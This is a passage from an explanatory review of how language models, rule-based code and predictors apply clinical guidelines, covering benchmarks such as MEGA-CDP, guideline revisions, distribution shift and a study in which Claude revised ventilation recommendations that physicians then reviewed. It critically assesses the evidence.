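A separate language model, acting as judge, compares every step the tested model wrote with every step of the reference pathway, and scores how well they match. Chen and colleagues turn each score into a distance $D$ between 0 (the same check) and 1 (unrelated). A method called dynamic time warping then pairs the two lists of steps from start to finish. One step may be paired with several, but the pairing can never go backwards. It chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance, and the pathway cost is the average distance over the $K$ pairs:

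$$\text{cost} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{i_k,\,j_k}$$

Say the reference pathway for our patient checks for a COPD exacerbation, then the pH, then the PaCO2. The model checks for the exacerbation and the PaCO2, but skips the pH. If the judge treats every pair as either identical or unrelated, the distances are:

| Reference step | Model's step: exacerbation | Model's step: PaCO2 |
|---|---|---|
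| Exacerbation | 0 | 1 |
| pH | 1 | 1 |
| PaCO2 | 1 | 0 |

The exacerbation and PaCO2 steps match perfectly. The pH step has to be paired with one of the two, at a distance of 1, so the cost is

$$\frac{0 + 1 + 0}{3} \approx 33\%$$

The model still correctly recommends ventilation, so its accuracy on this patient is perfect. But the pathway cost reveals a mistake that would matter for someone with a high PaCO2 and a normal pH.

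If the model checks all three conditions but looks at the PaCO2 before the pH, no pairing can match both blood tests without going backwards. The smallest total distance is 2, spread over three or four pairs, which gives a penalty of 67% or 50%. Swapping two checks is therefore penalized more than leaving one out, even though the order makes no difference when a rule requires both conditions. Order does matter in a guideline where the answer to one question determines the next. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) handles this more sensibly, because its scoring instructions for pathways on the MedGUIDE questions give full marks for a "clinically equivalent order".

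Chen and colleagues checked their measure against human judgement. Two people looked at 200 pairs of pathways and picked the one in each pair that was closer to the reference. The measure agreed with them 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. This supports using the measure to judge how closely a pathway resembles the reference, but it doesn't establish that pathways less like the reference are more dangerous.

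A model can also have a low pathway cost but poor accuracy. The reference pathways in the test have about six conditions on average. A model that gets the first five right and the last one wrong has a low pathway cost, but it may recommend the wrong treatment. GPT-5.4's results would fit that pattern, although the averages aren't enough to confirm it.

Pathway cost is only loosely connected to how often a model makes the right decision. Two versions of another model, Qwen3-30B, were both right 63.0% of the time, but the version that reasons at length before answering had a pathway cost of 50.2%, against 34.3% for the version that answers directly. Perhaps the reasoning version works through some conditions beforehand and leaves them out of its answer. Pathway cost covers only the steps a model writes down, which may not be the ones that produced its decision.

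### Errors in the reference pathways

GPT-5.2, not a clinician, wrote the reference pathways by converting each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions. It then wrote a patient case for each path. If it converted a guideline incorrectly, a model that applied that guideline correctly would lose marks.

Chen and colleagues used both language models and people to inspect material from 500 of the guidelines. They found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the pathways and fewer than 1% of the patient descriptions. If these figures are accurate, bad references explain at most one or two percentage points of error, while the models in the table were wrong 24% to 39% of the time.

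That estimate is probably too low. The inspection mainly covered contradictions between the tree, the pathway and the patient, and logic the guideline didn't support. Two careful readers can turn the same page of prose into different trees that are both consistent with it. Chen and colleagues also left out guidelines that consist mainly of flowcharts, which already set the order of the questions.

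The scores give some reason to be suspicious of the benchmark. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary workstation, came within about two points of GPT-5.4. It scored 60.9% from the full text alone, but in the MedDEx tests it reached 96.3% on this benchmark with the help of code, and the best system without that code passed 80%. The figures may not cover exactly the same cases, but they suggest that much of the difficulty lies in turning a guideline's prose into GPT-5.2's version of its logic. Some of that difficulty is a real weakness, since a doctor would expect the model to find the conditions in the text, but some may be reasonable disagreement with GPT-5.2's reading. To separate the two, clinicians would need to write pathways from the same guidelines independently.

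### When the model has to ask for the facts

The 16 models' accuracy fell by an average of 40.5 percentage points when they had to question a simulated patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy, at 45.4%. In one conversation it reached the right decision but left out some checks, added an unnecessary one, skipped ahead and reversed the order of others.

Part of the drop comes from the format, which let a model ask only one yes-or-no question at a time. Some models broke the rules or never finished, and GPT-5.4 completed only 74.8% of its conversations. Even if every unfinished conversation had been scored as an error, GPT-5.4 would have been right in only about 32% of those it completed.

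Another difficulty is that the simulated patient's description includes only the facts on one path through the tree. If a model asks about anything else, the language model playing the patient has to make up a realistic answer and stick to it. An invented "yes" could lead a model that follows the guideline perfectly to a different branch and a conclusion that is marked wrong. The 45.4% is therefore better read as a warning about incomplete information than as an estimate of how often a model would fail with real patients. A hospital record would already answer many of these questions, but it would also contain irrelevant and contradictory facts, which the simulated patients mostly lack.

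### Dietary advice and the exception about protein

Models do much better on short, familiar advice. *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots' dietary advice for 36 invented patients with cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver. Three specialists scored each answer on seven points from the guidelines, without knowing which chatbot had written it. ChatGPT averaged 7.00 out of 7, Claude 6.97, DeepSeek 6.94 and Qwen 6.44.

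The chatbots relied on their training and on web search and weren't given a guideline, so these scores don't measure how well a model applies one. Questions in the prompt about protein, meal frequency and other topics on the scoring list also made the task easier.

A model can give excellent general advice and still get the one recommendation specific to a patient's complication wrong. Twelve of the patients were recovering from hepatic encephalopathy, confusion that occurs when a damaged liver fails to clear toxins from the blood. Guidelines advise against routinely restricting these patients' protein, because they may lose muscle. Qwen made at least one major error for 11 of the 12, and the reviewers judged 8 of its answers potentially harmful. It made no major errors for the other 24 patients. DeepSeek made major errors for three of the 12 and Claude for two, while ChatGPT made none.

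### Changing the wording of the prompt

A program that follows fixed rules gives the same answer however someone phrases the request, but a language model may not. In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) tested this with 26 yes-or-no statements about treating a damaged tooth while preserving its living tissue. They asked four models about each statement repeatedly over three days, with and without the opening line "You are an experienced endodontist." The models again had to rely on what they already knew of the guideline.

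Overall accuracy was between 91% and 97%, but adding the role affected Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek differently. Gemini wrongly rejected 10.2% of the statements the guideline supports, up from 3.7%, and still wrongly accepted 1.6% of the others. The extra rejections could lead a dentist to perform a root canal treatment the patient didn't need. DeepSeek wrongly accepted fewer statements (6.3%, down from 10.3%) and no longer rejected any that the guideline supports.

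None of these changes within a model was statistically significant. Gemini's wrong answers rose from 4 out of 108 without the role to 11 with it. Each statement came up nine times per condition in the analysis, so different answers to a single statement could account for the whole increase. The study is a good reason to record the direction of errors, but weak evidence that assigning a role changes that direction.

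Worked examples have a larger effect, but they don't always help. In Zhou and colleagues' easiest baggage problems, one worked example raised GPT-4o from 2% to 32% and o1-preview from 54% to 63%. In the MedDEx experiments, nine worked examples made a small model much worse at choosing a lung cancer scenario. A prompt that helps with one guideline or model may not help with another.

Giving a model the rule may itself make its answers more consistent. *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* compares answers to 34 questions about anaesthesia for orthopaedic surgery, each asked three times. With guideline excerpts in the prompt, the answers did better in preference comparisons and varied less between attempts, although a model can also give the same wrong answer each time.

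### Models released since mid-2026

Results are far better in two recent tests that include much newer models. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) has 142 questions about Australian rules on drug subsidies, billing, vaccination, triage and doctors' legal duties. Epstein gave each question to 28 models, first on its own and then with the exact clause that contains the answer. A program rather than a language model marked the answers.

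Without the clause, accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 86.1%. Epstein then looked at the 791 cases in which a model had answered a question incorrectly at least once:

| Without the clause | With the clause | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 684 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 81 |
| Right | Wrong | 26 |

Adding the rule to the prompt fixed 86% of the failures. With the rule included, 107 answers were wrong, or about 3% of the total, including 26 that had been right without it. The models also gave an instruction in 82% of their answers to five vaccination questions for which the guideline deliberately gives none.

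Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all the answer keys, and nobody has yet reviewed them independently. He later found that one didn't match the current guideline, so reference answers written by a person can also be wrong.

The other test comes from Google. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) turned articles from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors, into open-ended cases about diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a fully acceptable plan in 96.2% of cases when its prompt contained the relevant excerpt, and in 92.4% when it contained the whole article. Nine primary care physicians working without AI scored 50.5% on a set of 200 cases. But Gemini 3.8 Flash also did the grading, so it may have scored answers that resembled its own too highly. Bergamaschi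 and colleagues calibrated the grader against physicians' ratings, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The gap between these scores and the 61% to 76% in the MEGA-CDP table reflects differences between the tasks more than improvements in newer models. Epstein's 28 models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 65.1% on MEGA-CDP, and several weaker ones, yet they averaged only about four errors each once they had the clause. Epstein supplied one clause and asked for one answer, whereas Chen and colleagues supplied a whole guideline, from which the model had to find and combine about six conditions. Google found a similar effect when it gave Gemini the whole article instead of the excerpt, which doubled the error rate from 3.8% to 7.6%.

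Newer models clearly recall more rules. It is less certain whether they are also better at following a long pathway, because MEGA-CDP's published results go no further than models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For now, the evidence supports putting a rule in the prompt when a person or a reliable search tool has already found the right passage, although an error rate of 3% would still mean 30 wrong decisions in every 1,000.

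## How each approach does on patients and guidelines it has not seen

Most tests of rule-following supply a guideline and an invented patient who fits it. Hospitals also face distribution shift, when patients or guidelines are unlike any their system has handled before.

Write $x$ for the facts in a patient's record and $y$ for the outcome or the correct decision. The developers' cases follow some joint distribution, which splits into two parts:

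$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ describes which patients arrive, and $P(y \mid x)$ describes what happens to them or what doctors should do. A new hospital can change both, because it admits different patients and its staff treat and record them differently. A rare kind of patient has a low $P(x)$, so the training data contain few or no examples, even though the correct decision may be well known. A revised guideline changes $P(y \mid x)$ by changing the correct decision for the same patient, as the 2026 guideline did when it gave our COPD patient a second option.

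### A new hospital

A predictor fitted to one hospital's cases could lose the most accuracy at another hospital, because some of the patterns it learned may reflect local habits. A ventilation rule in the prompt should still work there, since a pH of 7.31 means the same thing everywhere, as long as the software finds the right blood gas result. A rule that a language model learned in training should also still work, unless the model learned another country's version.

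The best-known loss of performance involved a sepsis predictor from Epic, an American supplier of health-record software. Epic built it on data from three health systems and reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the predictor when Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it in 2021. On about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, its AUROC was only 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it raised an alarm in 18% of stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Some of the drop may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than from the move to a new hospital.

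Some losses are easy to repair. Suppose NIV fails in 22% of patients at the hospital that built a predictor and in 10% at the hospital that adopts it. Suppose also that the patients in whom it fails look the same in both places, and so do those in whom it works. The predictor will then rank the new patients as well as it ranked the old ones, but its stated risks will be too high. To correct a stated risk of 20%, the new hospital converts it to odds and multiplies by the ratio between the two hospitals' overall odds of failure:

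$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.10/0.90}{0.22/0.78} \approx 0.098$$

Odds of 0.098 correspond to a risk of about 9%. This repair wouldn't have fixed Epic's predictor, because it doesn't change how the predictor ranks patients. But performance doesn't always drop sharply, and Lang1's fell only slightly between New York and Boston.

Language models can bring in rules from the wrong country. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, asked two models to update a German guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare group of blood cancers. The drafts were meant for German doctors but often presented drugs with American or Japanese approval as the current standard of care. Both models could search the web, so the mistake could have come from search results or from training. Supplying the exact local clause may help, since it fixed most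 of the failures on Epstein's Australian questions.

### A rare kind of patient

A predictor can't learn about a condition that never appears in its training cases, and the welfare-benefit networks didn't use two conditions that did appear in theirs. A written rule can include an exception in advance. The language model still has to recognize that the exception applies to this patient, and if the rule is in the weights rather than the prompt, the model also has to recall it.

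A rare patient may fall outside the guideline. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for checking medical advice, gives the example of an answer that recommended a statin to a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195 mg/dL. The answer cited American guidance that excludes people above 190. A statin may still have been the right drug, but the cited guidance did not support it. A rule executor would make the same mistake if its programmer had left out the upper limit.

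The small model that Staniek and colleagues trained on severity scores handled diagnosis codes it had not seen, as long as they belonged to classes it had seen. But the test used invented exceptions, and the rule linking a class to its exception never changed. Staniek and colleagues point out that a clinically new exception would be a different test.

All the models did worse when the definition of sepsis required a forecast of the patient's measurements over the next 24 hours. The definition specifies what to conclude from those measurements but doesn't help predict them, so a model still has to learn to do that from past patients.

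### Training on guideline text and on paired cases

How well a model applies a rule stored in its weights to unfamiliar patients seems to depend on how developers trained the rule in. The simplest method is to continue training on the guideline. Li and colleagues trained models for eight passes on the 55 cancer decision trees behind their MedGUIDE questions, then asked the questions with no tree in the prompt. Most models improved only slightly. Meditron-7B, an older medical model, nearly doubled its low score, but putting the tree in its prompt had already raised that score by 86%. Every question came from a tree in the training data, so the experiment did not test the models on unfamiliar guidelines.

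Staniek and colleagues also got better results from worked cases than from text. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama, given the definition and an example in its prompt, derived the total SAPS-II severity score correctly from its parts 53% of the time. A medical model of the same size, trained partly on publications about such guidelines, did so 60% of the time. Both did far worse than the Llama that had learned from worked cases.

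A likely reason is that a model trained on text learns to continue text. It may complete "NIV is recommended when the pH is" with "7.35 or below" even if no training example required it to use that number to decide about a patient.

Shen and colleagues trained their model, MedGuideX, on about 10,000 questions generated from 2,793 guideline programs. Roughly half of the questions changed one fact about a patient. In relative terms, training on these questions raised average accuracy by 10.28%, whereas training on plain guideline text lowered it by 9.08%.

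To see why changing one fact helps, take two versions of our patient that differ only in pH, 7.31 and 7.38. The ventilation rule recommends NIV for one and not for the other. Call the two versions $x$ and $x'$, the rule $f$, and a model that ignores pH $g$. Then

$$g(x) = g(x') \quad \text{but} \quad f(x) \neq f(x')$$

so the model must be wrong about one of them. It can't score above 50% on such pairs, however good it is at everything else. Ordinary cases rarely expose it like this, because patients with a low pH tend to be breathless and to have a high PaCO2 as well, and either sign can stand in for the pH. The pair does leave the exact threshold open, since any value from 7.31 up to just below 7.38 would fit. Training data need closer pairs to settle on 7.35.

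Shen and colleagues made these questions harder by hiding a fact. For example, a question might omit the PaCO2 but state that the guideline recommends NIV at a pH of 7.31. The model has to infer that the PaCO2 is above 45, then change the pH while keeping the PaCO2 fixed, and apply the rule again. Supervised fine-tuning worked better with a mixture of ordinary and changed cases than with either kind alone. But Shen and colleagues discarded the 788 of 7,993 changes that did not affect the decision. A model trained on the rest could learn that every change matters, and so change its decision when someone corrects an irrelevant detail such as the patient's address.

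Across 4,170 test questions, training corrected 325 of the original model's answers but also made 93 correct answers wrong. None of the tests came from the guidelines used in training, so the improvement carried over to new material. However, the tests were exam questions and diagnoses, and did not directly measure whether the model would follow a guideline it had never seen.

### Learning when a risk is high enough to act on

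Some rules are general enough to apply in any specialty. One of them determines how high a risk has to be before it justifies action. Suppose NIV has a probability $p$ of failing in our patient, and the doctor can call the intensive care team now or wait. Calling them when NIV would have worked is a false alarm, with cost $C_{FA}$. Waiting when NIV is going to fail is a miss, with cost $C_M$. The expected costs are

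$$\text{call: } (1-p)\,C_{FA} \qquad \text{wait: } p\,C_M$$

Calling is at least as good when $(1-p)\,C_{FA} \leq p\,C_M$, which rearranges to

$$p \geq \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_M}$$

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. At a risk of 20%, calling has an expected harm of 0.8 and waiting 1.8, so the doctor should call. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 0.5 and the doctor should wait.

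In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether six small language models could learn this rule from examples. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and education. They asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone. Then, in a new conversation, they added the costs and asked for a probability and a decision. The prompts described the costs in eight ways, including as insurance and as a bet, but never stated the threshold.

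When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability given in the same answer. Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned them on examples that paired each model's own earlier probability with the action it implied, keeping five of the 20 datasets out of training. For five of the six models, the error rate on those five datasets was within three percentage points of the rate on the other 15. For the sixth model, it was lower on the five new datasets. So a model can learn a decision procedure from examples and apply it to subjects the examples didn't cover.

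The models had more trouble with new ways of describing the costs. When training left out a whole class of descriptions, such as betting and trading, the models that answered directly got 16% to 43% of those decisions wrong. Models trained on written-out calculations did better overall, but they were also weakest on unfamiliar descriptions. If the same is true of guidelines, models might have more difficulty with an unfamiliar layout than with an unfamiliar disease.

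Training also helped when the prompt omitted one or both costs, so no threshold existed. Before training, models answering directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%. MedDEx could benefit from a similar check for missing information, because its code handles tumours that have not been tested for mutations the same way as tumours without mutations.

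The study measures whether decisions match the model's stated probability, which may be wrong. If a model gives a risk of 20% when the true risk is 5%, it can apply the 10% threshold correctly and still call the intensive care team when it shouldn't.

### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Developers have to spell out so much in training because fine-tuning can teach a fact without teaching what follows from it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared putting invented facts in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same facts.

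One set of facts gave each fictional person's name first and then a description, such as the director of a certain film. The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them, because it answered with other names that had followed descriptions in the training data. A guideline can pose the same difficulty. It might say that patients with a certain kind of COPD exacerbation should receive non-invasive ventilation (NIV), while a doctor with one free machine has to start from the treatment and work out which patients on the ward need it.

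The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge, which gave the fine-tuned model other ways to reach the answer. Medicine is such a body of knowledge, so the result for fictional film directors probably exaggerates the problem. Lampinen and colleagues also put the facts in a model's prompt, had it write out reversals and other consequences, and added this text to the training data. Fine-tuning then often did better than putting the facts in the prompt. MedGuideX does something similar, but uses programs to work out the consequences.

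Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) did not find the same advantage for the prompt in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They taught 18 open models artificial languages, in which a grammar determines which strings of symbols are valid, either by fine-tuning on examples or by putting the same examples in the prompt. They then checked whether the models assigned higher probabilities to valid strings than to corrupted ones. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same language. The two methods did equally well on other languages, but both worked only when those languages were close to the one in the examples.

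Applying a guideline is more like drawing conclusions from stated facts than recognising a grammar, so Lampinen and colleagues' result seems more relevant here. But they mainly tested one model, which is now old, and neither study used medical rules. The safer conclusion is that fine-tuning needs examples of the inferences a doctor will rely on, while prompting often does not.

### A revised guideline

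When a guideline is revised, rules in a prompt should be the easiest to update, because a hospital only has to replace the text. If the rules are written in code, a programmer has to change a branch and may have to add a field. For the 2026 ventilation guideline, the code would need an input for whether staff can watch the patient closely and switch to NIV promptly. A model that predicts outcomes may need no change at first, since a new recommendation doesn't change patients' physiology, but its forecasts can become less accurate as doctors adopt the new treatment. A model trained to imitate doctors will keep recommending the old treatment until someone retrains it on newer decisions. A rule in a language model's weights also stays the same until someone retrains the model.

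Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, measured how well models recall revised guidelines. Each of their 721 multiple-choice questions offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the outdated advice 15.1%. Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop where a model's training data ended. They suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training text because more people have cited them. A model can therefore have outdated knowledge of a guideline that was published well before the model's training ended.

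The models did even worse when asked what an older version of a guideline had recommended, with accuracy only 25% to 54% of what it was for current advice. This matters to anyone judging whether a doctor followed the guideline in force at the time.

Early attempts to train revisions into models went badly. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the commercial fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google. One update lowered the minimum age for a narcolepsy drug, pitolisant, from 18 to six, and a test question was about a seven-year-old. The fine-tuned models answered such new questions correctly 19% of the time on average, but that figure also covers updates to computer code and was pulled down by Google's models, which learned almost nothing. All these models are long out of date.

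Models with web search could not work out a guideline revision on their own either. In August 2025, Knauer and colleagues gave two such models the 2021 lymphoma guideline, two months before the committee published its update. The better model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, predicted 40% of the 30 important changes, counting partial matches as half. Both models tended to recommend changing practice based on early findings, while the committee was more cautious.

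A model follows a revised guideline much more often when it is given the text than when it relies on its training. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, tested GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization published new advice on hepatitis B. They wrote five cases on which the old and new versions differed. One patient had 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre and a raised liver enzyme, which qualified him for treatment under the new threshold of 2,000 but not the old one of 20,000. Seven physicians judged 51% of the answers consistent with the new guideline when GPT-4 relied on its training, and 91% when it had the document. The difference is large, though it comes from only five cases.

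Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 1,709 real guideline revisions, in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They put the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline in the prompt, then scored whether the answer identified the change, was clinically correct, and included every important part of the revision.

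| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of 14 models, but it applied about a fifth of the revisions incompletely. The test doesn't include the GPT-6 models, which might do better. GPT-5 extracted the revisions, checked them and graded the answers, so its misreadings could affect every stage. But when GPT-5.6 Sol regraded Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap between recognising a change and fully applying it was almost the same.

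Qwen3-4B did not fully apply 41.5% of the revisions, but only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content. More often, its answers left out a detail or an important qualification, or got the strength of the recommendation wrong. Outdated content was most common, at 10.7%, when the revision changed only how strong or certain a recommendation was. The model may have copied the old recommendation from the prompt instead of recalling it from training. A hospital could avoid some of these errors by removing the old text from the prompt, although a patient's earlier letters might still repeat it.

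Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness to 82.6%, but made no clear difference to how often the model fully applied a revision.

Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the answers and found that 144 had not fully applied the revision. They judged 61 of those clinically wrong and the other 83 acceptable. For our patient, an answer might correctly report that the 2026 guideline allows high-flow oxygen at a pH of 7.31 but omit the condition that staff must be able to switch to NIV promptly. If the ward has no ventilator free, the patient could die because of that omission.

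## Whether the rules are right for the patient

A system could apply every condition in the 2026 ventilation guideline and still choose badly for a particular patient. A guideline committee writes for groups of patients and relies on existing trials. Those trials may have left out people like this patient, or may not have compared the two treatments the doctor is choosing between.

### What a strong recommendation covers

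The advice to use NIV in COPD flare-ups rests on comparisons with low-flow oxygen, as Consultant360 notes in a summary of a more recent trial. Even a strong recommendation on that basis is little evidence on whether NIV is better than high-flow oxygen. In 2026, Goel and colleagues strongly recommended high-flow over ordinary oxygen for patients who are short of oxygen but have no excess carbon dioxide, but made no recommendation between high-flow and NIV. According to O'Rourke, they want that choice to depend on the patient, the clinician's expertise and the hospital's resources. Code that always returned "high-flow" for these patients would therefore apply a rule that they did not make.

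The 2017 guideline also has gaps. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care* that the guideline makes no recommendation for asthma or for a pandemic virus. They add that one patient may have pneumonia, fluid on the lungs and a COPD flare-up at once, along with a facial injury or a large beard that makes a mask hard to use.

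Trials tend to exclude patients with several diseases. *The Effects of Comorbidity on the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* warns that trial results may not apply to these patients, and that trials record harms incompletely. A rule that is right on average for trial participants can be wrong for a frail patient who would have been excluded.

### A learned recommendation, revised against the guidelines

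Where guidelines leave a choice open, hospital records might help. The San Diego team built a model called RepFlow-CFR that estimates each patient's chance of needing a breathing tube under either treatment, then takes the difference:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{tube} \mid \text{NIV}) - P(\text{tube} \mid \text{high-flow})$$

The model recommends NIV if the result is below −0.001, high-flow if it is above 0.001, and makes no recommendation in between. That threshold, a tenth of a percentage point, is a very small difference to act on. The model is designed to correct for the reasons doctors had for their choices, including unrecorded ones, but Lu and colleagues say they don't claim that their results are causal. Its AUROC for predicting who would need a breathing tube was 0.820 in San Diego, on a group that included its training cases, and 0.630 at a sister hospital in Irvine.

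In a second study, Lu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to align these recommendations with the guidelines. The study covered 1,261 intensive-care stays in which another model had flagged a high risk of needing a breathing tube. For each stay, Claude received summaries of the 2017 NIV guideline and a 2022 high-flow guideline, the latest blood gases and breathing measurements, and notes from the previous 72 hours. It also received RepFlow-CFR's recommendation and the 50 inputs that had most influenced that recommendation. Claude then made its own recommendation and explained it.

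| | NIV | High-flow | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by RepFlow-CFR | 891 | 252 | 118 |
| Recommended after Claude's revision | 759 | 205 | 297 |
| Of the revised group, received high-flow | 485 | 188 | 250 |

The number of patients for whom either treatment was acceptable changed the most. This seems sensible, given how much the guidelines leave undecided.

### Nineteen recommendations that matched, thirteen that doctors accepted

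Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 of the cases. They judged that 19 of Claude's recommendations matched the guidelines, but overall they agreed with only 13 (65%). This percentage is not an estimate for all 1,261 stays, because the team had picked varied and difficult cases, including some where Claude and RepFlow-CFR disagreed. Individually, the physicians agreed with 17, 14 and 15 of the recommendations. In several cases either treatment was acceptable.

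The reviewers found errors in 11 cases and thought that two of these could have caused severe harm or death. Three explanations contained incorrect statements, all of them clinically significant, and six left out important information. (Those add up to nine at most, and the article doesn't explain the other two.)

Some of the disagreements arose because Claude had missed reasons not to use NIV, such as right-sided heart failure, vomiting blood, or confusion. A mask is dangerous for someone who may vomit into it. The criteria in the prompt mostly covered when to use NIV, with little on when to avoid it, so part of the fault lies in the summary rather than the guidelines. Lu and colleagues say this was deliberate, because many of these dangers need a bedside check and may not be in the record yet. They plan to have the doctor go through a list of them before acting on a recommendation.

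That plan is reasonable, but the 95% agreement then means only that the doctor usually starts from a recommendation that matches the guideline. The doctor still has to find any facts that would overturn that recommendation.

### Nine patients out of seventeen

The study's most striking claim is about outcomes. The team compared patients whose treatment matched the revised recommendation with those whose treatment differed, and counted how many needed a breathing tube:

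| Revised recommendation | Treatment matched | Treatment differed |
|---|---|---|
| High-flow | 46 of 188 (24.5%) | 9 of 17 (52.9%) |
| NIV | 58 of 274 (21.2%) | 139 of 485 (28.7%) |

For the high-flow group, the abstract reports a relative increase in risk of 97.33% when the treatment differed. The counts in the same sentence give a larger number:

$$\frac{9/17}{46/188} \approx 2.16$$

That is an increase of about 116%. The full text explains the discrepancy. The team compared the 17 patients with all 205 who had a high-flow recommendation, including those 17. Of the 205, 55 (26.8%) needed a tube.

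Either way, the result depends on nine people, so the true rate in the smaller group could plausibly be from about 28% to 77%. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and two risk scores, patients whose treatment matched a high-flow recommendation had lower odds of needing a tube (odds ratio 0.68), but this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.29. The adjusted association is much weaker, probably because the regression seems to compare the 188 patients with everyone whose treatment differed, including the much larger NIV group. For NIV recommendations, the adjusted result was significant (odds ratio 0.66, p = 0.023). The team describes all these comparisons as exploratory.

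A bigger sample wouldn't solve the main problem, confounding, which also affects other hospital records. Suppose the choice of treatment made no difference, but 17 of the 205 patients looked exhausted and doctors gave those 17 NIV for that reason. If exhausted patients had a 53% chance of needing a tube on either treatment, and the rest had a 24% chance, the table would look the same as it does now, even though following the recommendation would have helped nobody.

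RepFlow-CFR's own estimates also make a large treatment effect hard to believe. In the first study, which covered a somewhat larger group, the patients it predicted would do better on high-flow had an average predicted benefit of only 0.7 percentage points, compared with the 28-point gap in the table. Claude's high-flow group was not the same set of patients, but it would have to be extremely different for the treatment to explain a gap that large.

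The Irvine results also call for caution. Treatment that matched RepFlow-CFR's recommendation was associated with more than 90% lower odds of death or discharge to a hospice, an implausibly large difference for a choice between two ways of supporting breathing. The model recommended high-flow for only 20 patients at Irvine, and five of them received NIV.

### Agreement with the doctors

The study also treats agreement with the doctors as a sign of improvement. Of the patients for whom RepFlow-CFR preferred high-flow, 68% received it, and this rose to 92% after Claude's revision. But most patients in this hospital received high-flow regardless of the recommendation. Across all patients for whom Claude chose one treatment over the other, its choice matched the doctors' 48% of the time, while always choosing high-flow would have matched 70% of the time.

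Even perfect agreement with past care couldn't show benefit, because a system that copied every decision would improve nothing.

The notes Claude read were written before the patient was flagged, so they couldn't record the treatment given afterwards, but they could contain the plan for it. A doctor might have written in a progress note, for example, that the patient hates the mask and should have high-flow overnight. The article doesn't report a test with such sentences removed. Claude wasn't simply copying plans, since it recommended NIV for 485 patients who went on to receive high-flow. Yet even a few revealed plans could distort the results for the group of 17. If the plan was high-flow and the patient then got NIV, a likely reason is that the patient had got worse in the meantime, and patients who are getting worse are more likely to need a breathing tube.

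### Trials that measure what happens to patients

A randomised trial avoids these difficulties. *High flow nasal cannula oxygen therapy versus non-invasive ventilation for acute exacerbations* reports one in COPD patients with a pH between 7.25 and 7.35 and a PaCO2 of at least 50, a group that would include our patient. The trial randomly assigned 113 patients to high-flow and 112 to NIV. Treatment failed, meaning that the patient needed a breathing tube or switched to the other treatment, in 25.7% of the high-flow group and 14.3% of the NIV group. The true difference could still be anywhere from almost nothing to 21 percentage points, and these failures include switches, which are much less serious than needing a breathing tube.

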